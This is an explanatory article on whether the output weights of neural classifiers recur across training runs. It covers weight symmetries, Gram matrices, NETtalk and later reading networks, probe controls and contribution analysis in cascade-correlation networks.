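# Do output weights agree across training runs when hidden units do not?

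## What can be compared between two trained networks

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the scores fit the labels on a set of examples. A run is one training from one random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data from different seeds tend to reach about the same accuracy with quite different weights. The difference is clearest in the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Unit 17 in one network usually has little to do with unit 17 in the other.

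The answer is less clear for output weights, because they connect a fixed set of classes to hidden units that differ from run to run. Whether these weights agree across runs depends on how agreement is defined, and the possible definitions give different answers even in a network with two hidden units and three classes.

### Features, readout and logits

A classifier splits into two parts. The first, usually by far the larger, turns the input x into the activations of the last hidden layer, an activation being the number that a unit produces for a given input. Write these activations as a list, h = f(x). The other part is the readout: a table of weights W, with one row for each class and one column for each hidden unit, and a list b with one bias for each class. The readout computes

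Wh + b,

which gives one number per class, the logit. The logit of class 3, for instance, is a sum: each activation times the weight that links its unit to class 3, plus the bias of class 3. Each of those products is one unit's contribution to the class for that input. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

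This form covers many models besides image classifiers. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, list language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 among its instances. In these models, the classes are the possible next words or word pieces, and the readout is usually called the unembedding.

### Labels fix the rows of W but not the columns

Each output unit stands for the same class in every run, because every run trains on the same labels. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that class outputs have "clear and universal semantics", so two networks' outputs can be compared directly, class by class. The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Exchanging two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 128 units has 128!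 orderings (about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵, by the count that Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) give in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*), and nothing in the data favours one over another.

So only the rows of W have a meaning that holds across runs. To compare anything that involves the columns, a researcher must first fit an alignment, a map that brings one network's activations into the coordinates of the other's. A table with classes along both sides can be compared entry by entry without an alignment. Truong and Phan (2026) use such tables in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, for five networks trained on handwritten digits. They summarise a readout's behaviour as a ten-by-ten table of average logits, with one row for each true digit, and can compare two tables even when they come from entirely different images.

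Because the outputs are anchored to the classes, some agreement between them is expected whatever the hidden units do. Two networks that are each right on 98% of test images must give the same answer on at least 96% of them. In every run that works, the row of W for class 3 has to give a high score to the activations that 3s produce. If 4s look like 9s in the data, the logits for 4 and 9 will tend to rise together in any competent network, quite possibly even in a classifier with no hidden layer. This kind of agreement comes from the images and labels, so it is not evidence that training found the same internal solution twice. A claim about recurring output weights therefore needs a baseline for how much agreement the data and labels would have produced anyway.

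### An example with two hidden units

Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and all biases are zero. The readout has the row (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (−1, −1) for class 3. For an input with h = (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and −3. Softmax then gives class 1 a probability of about 73%, class 2 about 27% and class 3 about 0.5%.

We can describe W without referring to particular hidden units by taking inner products between its rows, which means multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results. The Gram matrix of the readout is the table of these inner products for every pair of classes. It gives the length of each class's weight vector and its angle to the others.

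Now change the coordinates of the hidden layer in two different ways, and change W each time to compensate.

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (4, 0.5) |
| Row for class 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Row for class 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Row for class 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Logits | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
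| Inner product of each row with itself | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.25, 4, 4.25 |
| Inner products of classes 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 0, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 | 0, −0.25, −4 |

The rotation changes five of the six weights but not the Gram matrix, because rotating all the vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The stretch doubles the activation of one unit and halves that of the other, which changes the Gram matrix but leaves the logits the same. In the original network, the vector for class 3 is at 135 degrees to the vectors for classes 1 and 2. After the stretch, it is at 104 degrees to class 1 and 166 degrees to class 2. Someone who used the Gram matrix to judge which classes the network represents as opposites would therefore reach different conclusions about two networks with identical outputs.

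Both changes follow one rule. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ does not change the logits, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that the converse holds under certain conditions, including that there are at least as many classes as hidden units. Under those conditions, if two networks have equal logits, such a matrix relates them.

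The stretch preserves every contribution, because 0.5 × 4 equals 1 × 2, but a rotation generally does not. Rotating the example by 45 degrees changes the two contributions to class 1 from 2 and 0 to 0.5 and 1.5, though their sum is still 2.

### Which of these changes a network can make

The algebra so far covers only the last step. A real network also has to produce the altered activations, and its hidden units limit what it can produce. Many classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLU), which leave a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit never outputs −1, so the network cannot produce the rotated h in the example. Rotating before the ReLU does not help either, because it can give the same activations to two inputs that used to have different logits. The sums (2, 1) and (2, 5) rotate to (−1, 2) and (−5, 2), and ReLU turns both into (0, 2). No readout can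 then separate the two inputs. The stretch is still possible, because doubling a sum before ReLU gives the same result as doubling it afterwards.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed that the only invertible linear changes that pass through a ReLU layer are reorderings of the units and positive rescalings of individual units. In a small image network, they applied either a random one of these changes or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). This training recovered much more of the lost accuracy after one of these changes than after a rotation.

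Deng and colleagues prove that no nonlinear change of the weights can preserve the network's function at every weight setting, as long as the change is a sufficiently smooth map defined on all possible settings. Individual networks can still have extra freedom. For example, if a unit outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that a region of weight settings with positive volume has no such extra freedom, which is weaker than saying that almost all settings have none. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), reports that experiments in the same line of work found extra freedom to be rarer in wide networks and more common in deep ones. The claim that only reordering and rescaling preserve the function therefore applies to the generic case.

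Rescaling single units in a ReLU network changes the Gram matrix but leaves the network's function exactly the same, so the function does not determine the Gram matrix. Deng and colleagues point out, however, that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pushes each unit towards a balance between its incoming and outgoing weights. Two runs with the same recipe should therefore reach similar scales, which at least partly justifies comparing their Gram matrices. The comparison may not be justified across different recipes.

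Rotations, and stretches along directions that mix several units, may approximately relate the hidden layers of two separately trained ReLU networks, but they are not ways of rewriting a single network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues give a reason to expect rotations in particular. The usual random starting weights have no preferred direction, so rotating a layer's activations by a fixed amount leaves the distribution of possible training courses unchanged, while an arbitrary stretch would not. They also observe that the directions in which activations vary most are similar from run to run, a similarity that an arbitrary stretch would destroy. A rotation between runs still has to be fitted and checked. When Truong and Phan used the best-fitting rotation to transfer a readout from one of their networks to another, a relative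 error of roughly 13% remained in the logits for the pairs they examined most closely.

Other kinds of unit have other exact symmetries. Negating the input to a tanh unit negates its output, so flipping the unit's sign leaves the network's output unchanged if its outgoing weights are flipped too. Rotating a pair of units by 90 degrees is the same as swapping them and flipping the sign of one, so a tanh network allows that rotation, but not one of 45 degrees. Some parts of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow arbitrary rotations or even any invertible map, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes.

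All of this keeps the number of hidden units fixed. Adding spare units lets the hidden geometry vary even more. If a third unit is added to the example with zero weight to every class, W keeps its Gram matrix and the logits do not change, but the distances between inputs in the hidden layer can take almost any value. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses such additions, along with duplications and rescalings, to construct small networks that compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated hidden geometry. It also gives examples of networks with different functions and very similar geometry. These constructions show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights makes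 the geometry unique again.

### Centring the weights

Softmax adds one more freedom, which involves only the readout. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts every logit for a given input by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. In the example, adding (1, 1) gives the rows (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the logits 5, 4 and 0. The gaps between logits stay the same, but the Gram matrix changes. The weight vectors of classes 1 and 2 were perpendicular and now have a cosine of 0.8.

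The remedy is to subtract the average row from every row before comparing the weights. The original rows already average to zero, so subtracting the average from the shifted rows recovers them. Plain gradient descent on the usual softmax loss never changes the average row, because the updates to the different classes sum to zero at every step. Without weight decay, the average row therefore keeps its random initial value, and comparing weights without subtracting it means comparing some of the noise from the random seeds.

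### The question at each level

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, states that a network's function determines a property of its hidden representation only if that property is the same for every admissible pairing of features and readout that computes the function. The same test applies to the readout. Single weights fail it, and so does the Gram matrix unless something fixes the scales. Two networks with the same W can still make different predictions. If the other network has the example's W but produces h = (1, 2) for the same input, the prediction switches from class 1 to class 2. Networks can also predict the same class with different probabilities. Doubling every logit in the example raises the probability of class 1 from 73% to 88% without changing the prediction.

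Whether the output weights agree can mean several things. Comparing single weights requires first pairing up the hidden units of two runs, then checking whether the weight from a unit to class 3 predicts the weight from its partner to class 3. The Gram matrix, the centred table of inner products between classes, needs no pairing. The test is whether it recurs across runs by more than the data and labels would cause anyway. One can also compare the hidden layers as a whole, by checking whether a single fitted map carries the activations of one run onto those of another closely enough for the readout to transfer as well. Finally, one can compare the functions the networks compute, by checking whether their logits match up to a shared shift on inputs that neither saw in training, and whether they choose the same wrong class when both are wrong.

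## Reading-aloud networks and their output weights

An early comparison of networks trained from different random starts used NETtalk, a system that learns to turn written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave the network a window of seven letters that slides along the text one letter at a time. The network has to pronounce the middle letter, using the other six as context. The context matters because the same letter can have different sounds, as "c" does in "cat" and "center".

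Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter plus three for punctuation and word boundaries. The resulting 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 outputs. Every hidden and output unit passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Of the outputs, 21 stand for articulatory features, such as voicing or tongue height, and five mark stress and syllable boundaries, so no single output stands for a whole phoneme. The network's answer is the phoneme whose feature code lies at the smallest angle to the 26 outputs.

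### Three networks with similar clusters

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that had reached 95% accuracy on the 1,000 most common words of a dictionary. They listed 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as k, and averaged the hidden activations over all occurrences of each one. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. They then arranged the points in a tree using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left.

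The first branch of the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but the trees were the same, "with some differences in the details".

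The structure that recurs across runs is a property of the hidden layer as a whole. The distances between points do not depend on how the units are numbered, so one can compare the trees without first pairing up units. The calculation does not use the output weights. The paper reports only that the weights in general differ, which the arbitrary numbering of hidden units would cause anyway. It includes no Gram matrix or similar comparison for the 26 outputs, so NETtalk leaves open whether the output weights have structure that recurs.

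The evidence for the hidden layer is also fairly thin, with only three networks, no measure of how closely their trees agree, and no comparison with untrained networks. Some agreement would come from the task itself. Inputs with the same middle letter share an active input unit, which makes their hidden activations more alike even when the weights are random. The training targets also push the vowels together, because the feature codes specify a tongue height for vowels but not for ordinary consonants.

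### A vowel map already present in the spelling

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, replaced the articulatory codes with 55 outputs, each standing for a single phoneme or special symbol. The network trained on more than half of a 20,000-word dictionary and pronounced 90% of the phonemes correctly in 1,000 new words. Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes, correlated every pair of averages and clustered the phonemes by those correlations. Vowels and consonants again separated almost completely. The vowels then split by whether the tongue is at the front or back of the mouth, and after that by its height. The consonants grouped around the letters that usually spell them.

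Rosenberg also applied factor analysis, which tries to explain many correlated variables by a few underlying ones, to ten simple vowels. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. One weighted combination of them had a correlation of 0.96 with textbook values for tongue position, and another matched tongue height equally well. Ten vowels are few for such a fit, but each combination explained about 92% of the variation in the textbook values, while three unrelated factors would explain only about a third on average.

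The network receives no information about tongues, and Rosenberg found that spelling patterns in the dictionary explain most of why it arranges vowels this way. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for example, both take the letters "o" and "u" about equally often. A table of how often each vowel takes each letter, put through the same factor analysis, predicted tongue position with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for tongue height was 0.79, which was not statistically significant.

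This is an example of the baseline problem. Any two networks that learn English spelling from this dictionary should end up with roughly the same front-to-back order of vowels, because that order is in the data.

### A network that reads exceptions correctly

A few years later, Bullinaria studied the output weights themselves in a larger descendant of NETtalk. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994) reported the first results, and a later chapter, *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, expanded them. The network has a 13-letter window, 300 hidden units and two sets of 38 outputs. Each set has one unit per phoneme, and there are two sets because a letter such as the "x" in "box" can stand for two sounds. The network learned to pronounce all of its 2,998 one-syllable training words and 98.8% of 166 made-up ones. About 30 hidden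 units would have been enough for the training words, but Bullinaria used 300 to model brain damage, which requires a network that gets worse gradually as it loses units.

The training words include exceptions such as "pint", which has a long i although "tint" has a short one, and "give", which has a short i although "gibe" has a long one. The network pronounces all four correctly, so a faithful picture of its hidden layer should place "pint" with the long-i words and "give" with the short-i words. Hierarchical clustering of 72 words containing the letter i put both in the wrong group, next to words with similar spellings. It also misplaced whole families such as "bind", "find" and "mind". The distances between the points were all similar (3.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8), so the tree depended on small differences.

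A hypothetical layer with two hidden units shows how a network can be right about "pint" while clustering is wrong. Suppose the output for the long i has weights (0, 10) and a bias of −5.

| Word | Hidden activations | Logit for the long i |
|---|---|---|
| tint | (0.9, 0.4) | −1 |
| pint | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| pine | (0.1, 0.7) | 2 |

"Pint" lies at a distance of 0.22 from "tint" and 0.71 from "pine", so clustering groups it with "tint". But most of the distance between "pint" and "pine" comes from the first unit, which does not affect the output, so the output groups "pint" with "pine". In Bullinaria's network, the 76 outputs can depend on at most 76 of the hidden layer's 300 dimensions. Activations can vary along the other 224 without changing any output, but clustering counts that variation in full.

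Principal component analysis (PCA) has the same weakness. It centres the points on their average and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table that records how each pair of units varies together. A plot of the first two or three gives the best linear summary of the variance in that many dimensions. In the invented example, the first component captures 97% of the variance and places "tint" at 0.34, "pint" at 0.18 and "pine" at −0.52, which still groups the words wrongly. In the reading network, the first three components captured only 24% of the variance. They separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but misplaced many exceptions.

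Directions of high variance can also miss what separates the classes in much larger models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports the angle, in 12 language models, between the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests and the first principal component of the activations on harmless requests. The angle averaged 82 degrees, close to a right angle.

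Multidimensional scaling places the points on a plane, not necessarily by projection, and adjusts their positions until the rank order of their distances matches the order in the full space as closely as possible. For the averages of 65 letter-to-sound correspondences, Bullinaria obtained a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original distances, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. Exception words moved towards the edges of the clusters, but most were still in the wrong cluster. A more accurate map of the distances cannot help much when directions that don't affect the outputs count as much towards those distances as directions that do.

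### Discriminant analysis and random groups

Discriminant analysis uses labels to find the direction in the hidden layer that best separates two groups, such as words with a long i and words with a short i. Projecting each word's activations onto a direction gives one number per word. The variance of these numbers comes from the gap between the group averages and the spread within each group. The best direction has the largest between-group share of the variance. This share is 1 when neither group has any spread and 0 when the two averages are equal.

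Bullinaria ran the method on the true groups and then on groups assigned at random. The last column of the table gives the theoretical average share for random groups, which is the number of hidden units divided by one less than the number of points, up to a maximum of 1.

| Points | Share, true groups | Share, random groups | Predicted for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1 |
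| 511 (all training cases) | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

With 160 points in 300 dimensions, there is generally a direction that gives one value to every member of any chosen group and another value to all other points, so a perfect score is no evidence of a real distinction. With 511 points, the true groups scored higher than the random ones, but the random groups still scored 0.61, which is high for groups with no real distinction behind them.

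The direction fitted to the true groups also failed on words outside the training set, even where the network pronounced them correctly. Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 words and non-words to determine the direction more precisely. The share fell to 0.83, and thousands of words lay in a region where the two groups overlapped. Adjusting the direction step by step until it classified every word correctly lowered the share to 0.73, but the words near its border were not the ones that were borderline for the network itself. The same adjustment could also separate the training words into random groups. A flat boundary in 300 dimensions can usually separate a random split of up to about 600 points. With 30 hidden units, the limit is about 60 points, and Bullinaria could no longer separate the random groups.

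### Projecting onto the output weights

The network's output weights are directions that separate its phonemes. Projecting a word's hidden activations onto a phoneme's weights and adding the bias gives that phoneme's logit, and the output is the sigmoid of the logit. Because the sigmoid always increases, ranking words by the projection gives the same order as ranking them by the output, so the rank correlation is 1 for any set of words, including new ones.

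For the long and short i, the relevant direction is the difference between the two phonemes' weight vectors. Projecting the words onto it gave a between-group share of 0.72, lower than for any direction fitted to the true groups. Training does not specifically maximise this share. Once an output is close to 0 or 1, moving a word further out hardly changes the output, so training leaves the words in each group spread out.

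With 300 hidden units, the discriminant direction lay 113 degrees from the network's own direction, or 67 degrees ignoring sign. The version adjusted to classify every word was 63 degrees away. With 30 units, the angles shrank to 24 and 3 degrees. Much of the difference comes from spare dimensions, along which the words hardly vary. Adding a large amount of such a direction to a set of weights barely changes the scores, so two sets of weights can be far apart and still classify words alike. A large angle alone therefore doesn't prove that they measure different things. The mismatch in the words near the border is better evidence that they did in this case.

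On a plot of the long-i projection against the short-i projection, "pint" and "give" fall on the correct sides of the border. The words nearest the border are mostly exceptions, regular words with irregular neighbours (such as "hive", which has "give" as a neighbour), and words like "wind" with two pronunciations. Bullinaria then damaged the network by shrinking all its weights by a common factor. The points drifted roughly in parallel across the plot, and those that started nearest the border tended to cross first. The network's first errors were mainly on rare exception words, which it often pronounced as if they were regular. Patients with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

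The rank agreement follows from arithmetic, so it is not a discovery about the network. It also depends on having one output per class. In the original NETtalk, a projection would give the strength of a feature such as voicing, and one would still have to combine 26 of them to get a phoneme. A softmax readout weakens the guarantee slightly because the probability of a class also depends on the other logits, but the difference between two logits still determines the exact odds between their classes.

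The logit lens is a closely related modern method, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes as decoding a language model's intermediate activations with its unembedding. This reproduces the model's output at the last hidden layer, but is not guaranteed to at earlier layers, because the layers in between can still change the activations. A variant called the tuned lens therefore adds a fitted map for each layer.

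Bullinaria analysed single networks, one with 300 hidden units and one with 30, and did not compare runs from different seeds. The results therefore describe each network's own readout and leave open whether another run would produce a similar one. The chapter does report one figure that could have been compared across runs. The weight vectors of the 38 phonemes were nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of 84 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. These angles are part of the information in a Gram matrix, and they need no centring here because separate sigmoids do not allow the shift that softmax does. But random vectors in 300 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so an average close to 90 degrees in a second run would have been weak evidence of agreement. A better test would have been whether the same pairs of phonemes departed from 90 degrees. The chapter also discusses contribution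 analysis, which studies single hidden units.

### Probes and their controls

A discriminant direction is an example of what is now called a probe, a new classifier trained on a network's frozen activations. Probes became a standard tool for studying language models, and Bullinaria's difficulty with random groups arose again. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can predict them correctly only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

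A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 4.5 points, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

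Bullinaria's random groups differ from these controls because he measured how well a direction fitted the same cases he had assigned to groups at random. Hewitt and Liang assigned tags to words and tested the probe on new sentences, but most of the words recur in those sentences, so memorised tags could also help there. Some current work shuffles the labels of individual examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task fell to 33% with shuffled labels, compared with 69 to 91% with the real labels across 13 language models. Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn that would carry over to new examples, so even a probe with a great capacity to memorise should score near chance. This control is good for catching errors in the evaluation, but is of little use for measuring how much a probe can memorise.

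A better control preserves any shortcut the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes could score well just by inferring a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

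Selectivity can be low even when the information is present. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for two measures of sentence structure stayed negative throughout training. These measures depend on the whole sentence, so they can be harder to read off than a random tag, which depends on a single word.

Controls with random labels also do not show whether the network had to learn anything. Hewitt and Liang ran a linear probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors and got 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% from ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity did differ, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general warning. In its simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden variables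 almost perfectly from a random, untrained network once the network had about 100 units. Probe accuracy therefore does not distinguish wide random networks, where the variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variance, from a network trained with weight decay, where they accounted for 99%.

A direction may pass these tests even if the network never uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise researchers to report controls, prefer simple probes and test whether the network's behaviour depends on what the probe finds. One such test is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how the outputs change. At the last hidden layer, researchers can calculate the direct effect on the logits from the readout, without an experiment. Removing a direction perpendicular to every row of W changes no logit.

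Barez and colleagues also ask for results from several seeds and data splits. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why, using networks that solve puzzles such as mazes and Sudoku. Probe directions for the same target had a cosine of only about 0.71 across seeds, or roughly 45 degrees, and on the mazes high accuracy did not guarantee a reproducible direction.

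## Output contributions in small networks trained three times

Bullinaria's projections give each word one logit per phoneme, and each logit is the sum of 300 contributions and a bias. Contribution analysis examines the separate terms of such a sum. In the mid-1990s Thomas Shultz, a psychologist at McGill University, and several co-authors applied it to networks trained three times on the same task. The hidden units and output weights differed from run to run, but the contributions seemed to have a common structure.

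### Weight times activation

Sanger introduced the method in 1989, on a small version of NETtalk. According to Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Sanger multiplied an output weight by the activation of the unit that feeds it and by the sign of the target. The sign is +1 if the output should be on for that input and −1 if it should be off, so a positive product means that the unit pushes the output towards the right answer. Shultz's group calls a contribution scaled if it includes this sign and unscaled if it doesn't. Bullinaria describes a variant that uses the sign of the output's logit instead, which gives the same result when the network is right.

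The product of a unit's output weight and activation can be more informative than either one alone. A weight of 8 from a unit with activation 0.01 adds 0.08 to a logit, and a weight of 0.1 from a unit with activation 0.9 adds 0.09. The two units have nearly the same effect on the logit for this input, even though the first unit's weight is 80 times as large and the second unit's activation is 90 times as large.

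Multiplying also removes some arbitrary differences between runs, since flipping the sign of a tanh unit or rescaling a ReLU unit leaves its contributions unchanged.

Sanger arranged the contributions in a three-dimensional block, by output unit, hidden unit and input pattern, and ran PCA on slices of it. A slice for one output unit shows how the contributions to that output are divided among the hidden units, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to. Shultz and Elman flattened the block into a table with one row for each input pattern and one column for each output weight. PCA on this table gives each pattern a score and each output weight a loading on every component. The loading measures how closely the weight's contribution follows that component.

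The scores can be compared across runs without matching hidden units, because each score belongs to an input pattern and the input patterns are the same in every run. Each loading belongs to a particular weight, so most loadings have no obvious counterpart in another run.

### Networks that grow during training

Shultz's group used a training method called cascade-correlation. Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, start with no hidden units and connect every input directly to every output. They train these connections until the error stops falling, and then train a pool of candidate hidden units, each with its own random starting weights. A candidate receives all the inputs and the activations of any hidden units already in the network. Its training maximises

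S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |,

where Vₚ is the candidate's activation for pattern p, Eₚₒ is the remaining error at output o, and the bars mark averages over patterns. The best candidate joins the network, its incoming weights stay fixed from then on, and all the output weights train again. The cycle repeats until the error is small enough.

Because S uses an absolute value, a candidate scores equally well whether its activation rises or falls as the error rises. Its output weight then takes whichever sign reduces the error. Two runs can therefore recruit units with opposite activations and opposite output weights, and the contributions will still match.

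Fahlman and Lebiere ran one task 100 times and got networks with 12 to 19 hidden units, so two runs often have different numbers of output weights. The direct connections from inputs to outputs have counterparts in every run, because the inputs and outputs have fixed meanings. Shultz and Elman studied contributions because an analysis of hidden activations alone misses what the inputs add through these direct connections.

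### Three tasks, and a problem with scaling

Shultz and Elman trained three networks on each of three kinds of task. The first is a continuous version of exclusive or (XOR), with two inputs between 0 and 1. The answer is positive if exactly one input is in the upper half of its range. The second is an arithmetic task in which the network receives two digits and a comparison number, and has to classify the sum or product of the digits as greater than, less than or equal to that number. Some networks learned only addition, some only multiplication and some both. The third is to tell two interlocking spirals apart. Each spiral has 97 points and winds three times around the origin.

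The three networks had different loadings for XOR, but all separated the four quadrants of the input square. On addition, the first component in every network separated "greater" from "less", with "equal" in the middle, and the second separated "equal" from the other two. On the spirals, the points with extreme scores formed an hourglass, tilted differently in each network.

The trouble with these results is that the sign of the target puts the right answers into the table. The bias, which appears in the analysis of the multiplication networks, is the clearest case. It acts like a unit whose activation is always 1, so its scaled contribution is a constant times the sign of the right answer. The arithmetic networks have two outputs, with these target signs:

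| Answer | Output 1 | Output 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater | + | − | 2 | 0 |
| Less | − | + | −2 | 0 |
| Equal | + | + | 0 | 2 |

Shultz and Elman used 45 "greater", 45 "less" and 10 "equal" problems. For these problems, PCA on the two columns of signs alone gives their difference as the first component and their sum as the second. Shultz and Elman found the same pattern in all three addition networks. Since the pattern can appear without any trained weights, the agreement between the three networks is weak evidence that they learned a common structure.

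On the spirals, scaling instead hides which spiral a point is on. Each point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other, and the networks learned to give the two points contributions of equal size and opposite sign. Multiplying by the target sign reverses the contributions for one of the points, so their rows in the table become identical and no component can separate them.

Shultz and Elman noticed that scaling obscured the spirals and pointed out that the network has no access to the target when it computes an output. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, stopped scaling by sign and reported more interesting results. However, an unscaled contribution doesn't show whether a unit helped or hindered the right answer.

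### Standardising removes the size of the weights

Both of these analyses applied PCA to the correlation matrix, which is equivalent to first standardising each contribution by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane used the covariance matrix, which preserves each contribution's variance.

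An unscaled contribution is wa, where w is fixed after training and a varies from pattern to pattern. Its standard deviation is |w| times that of a. Dividing by it gives

(wa − wā) / (|w| sd(a)) = ± (a − ā) / sd(a).

The correlation matrix of the contributions keeps only the sign of each output weight w, so PCA on that matrix is an analysis of activations. The size of w also cancels from scaled contributions. Shultz and Elman chose contributions because they combine weights with activations, but their components therefore contained no information about how large the output weights were.

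An example with two hidden units and one output shows the difference. Suppose unit A has activations 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 on four patterns and an output weight of 4. Unit B has activations 0.5, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.5 and an output weight of 0.4. The last two columns give each pattern's score on the first component.

| Pattern | Right answer | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Logit | Score, covariance | Score, correlation |
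|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 2 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 2 | + | 2 | −0.12 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | − | −2 | 0.12 | −1.88 | −2.00 | −0.19 |
| 4 | − | −2 | −0.20 | −2.20 | −2.00 | −1.56 |

With the covariance matrix, the first component nearly matches A's contribution and captures 99% of the variance. It places the four patterns in two tight groups, much as the logits do. With the correlation matrix, A and B count equally. The first component captures 62% of the variance, and patterns 2 and 3 are closer to each other than either is to the pattern that shares its answer.

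Raising B's weight from 0.4 to 40 changes the logits to 22, −10, 10 and −22, so the network gets patterns 2 and 3 wrong. The correlation scores are the same as for the original network, which got all four patterns right, so the correlation analysis misses something important about how the outputs arise. The covariance analysis does change, because its first component switches to B.

The variance of contributions doesn't measure their influence on the output. For a single output, only the sum of the contributions matters, so two large contributions that cancel on every pattern can dominate the covariance matrix without affecting the logit.

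### Results with the covariance matrix

Shultz and colleagues again trained three networks on each task. They chose the number of components with a scree test, which finds the point after which further components explain little additional variance. They then applied a varimax rotation, which turns the chosen components so that each depends strongly on a few contributions and weakly on the rest. They report percentages for one network per task and describe the other two as similar.

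The XOR networks recruited five or six hidden units. In the one network reported in detail, three components captured 96.0% of the variance. The largest, with 44.3%, separated positive from negative answers. The other two, with 26.1% and 25.6%, varied with x and y.

The arithmetic networks learned both addition and multiplication and recruited seven or eight hidden units. The largest component, with 51.1% of the variance, separated "greater" from "less". The next, with 20.2%, separated addition from multiplication. Two smaller components, with 10.6% and 7.0%, each varied with one of the two digits. On the component for the first digit, the 20 problems at one extreme had an average first digit of 8.25, and the 20 at the other had an average of 0.55.

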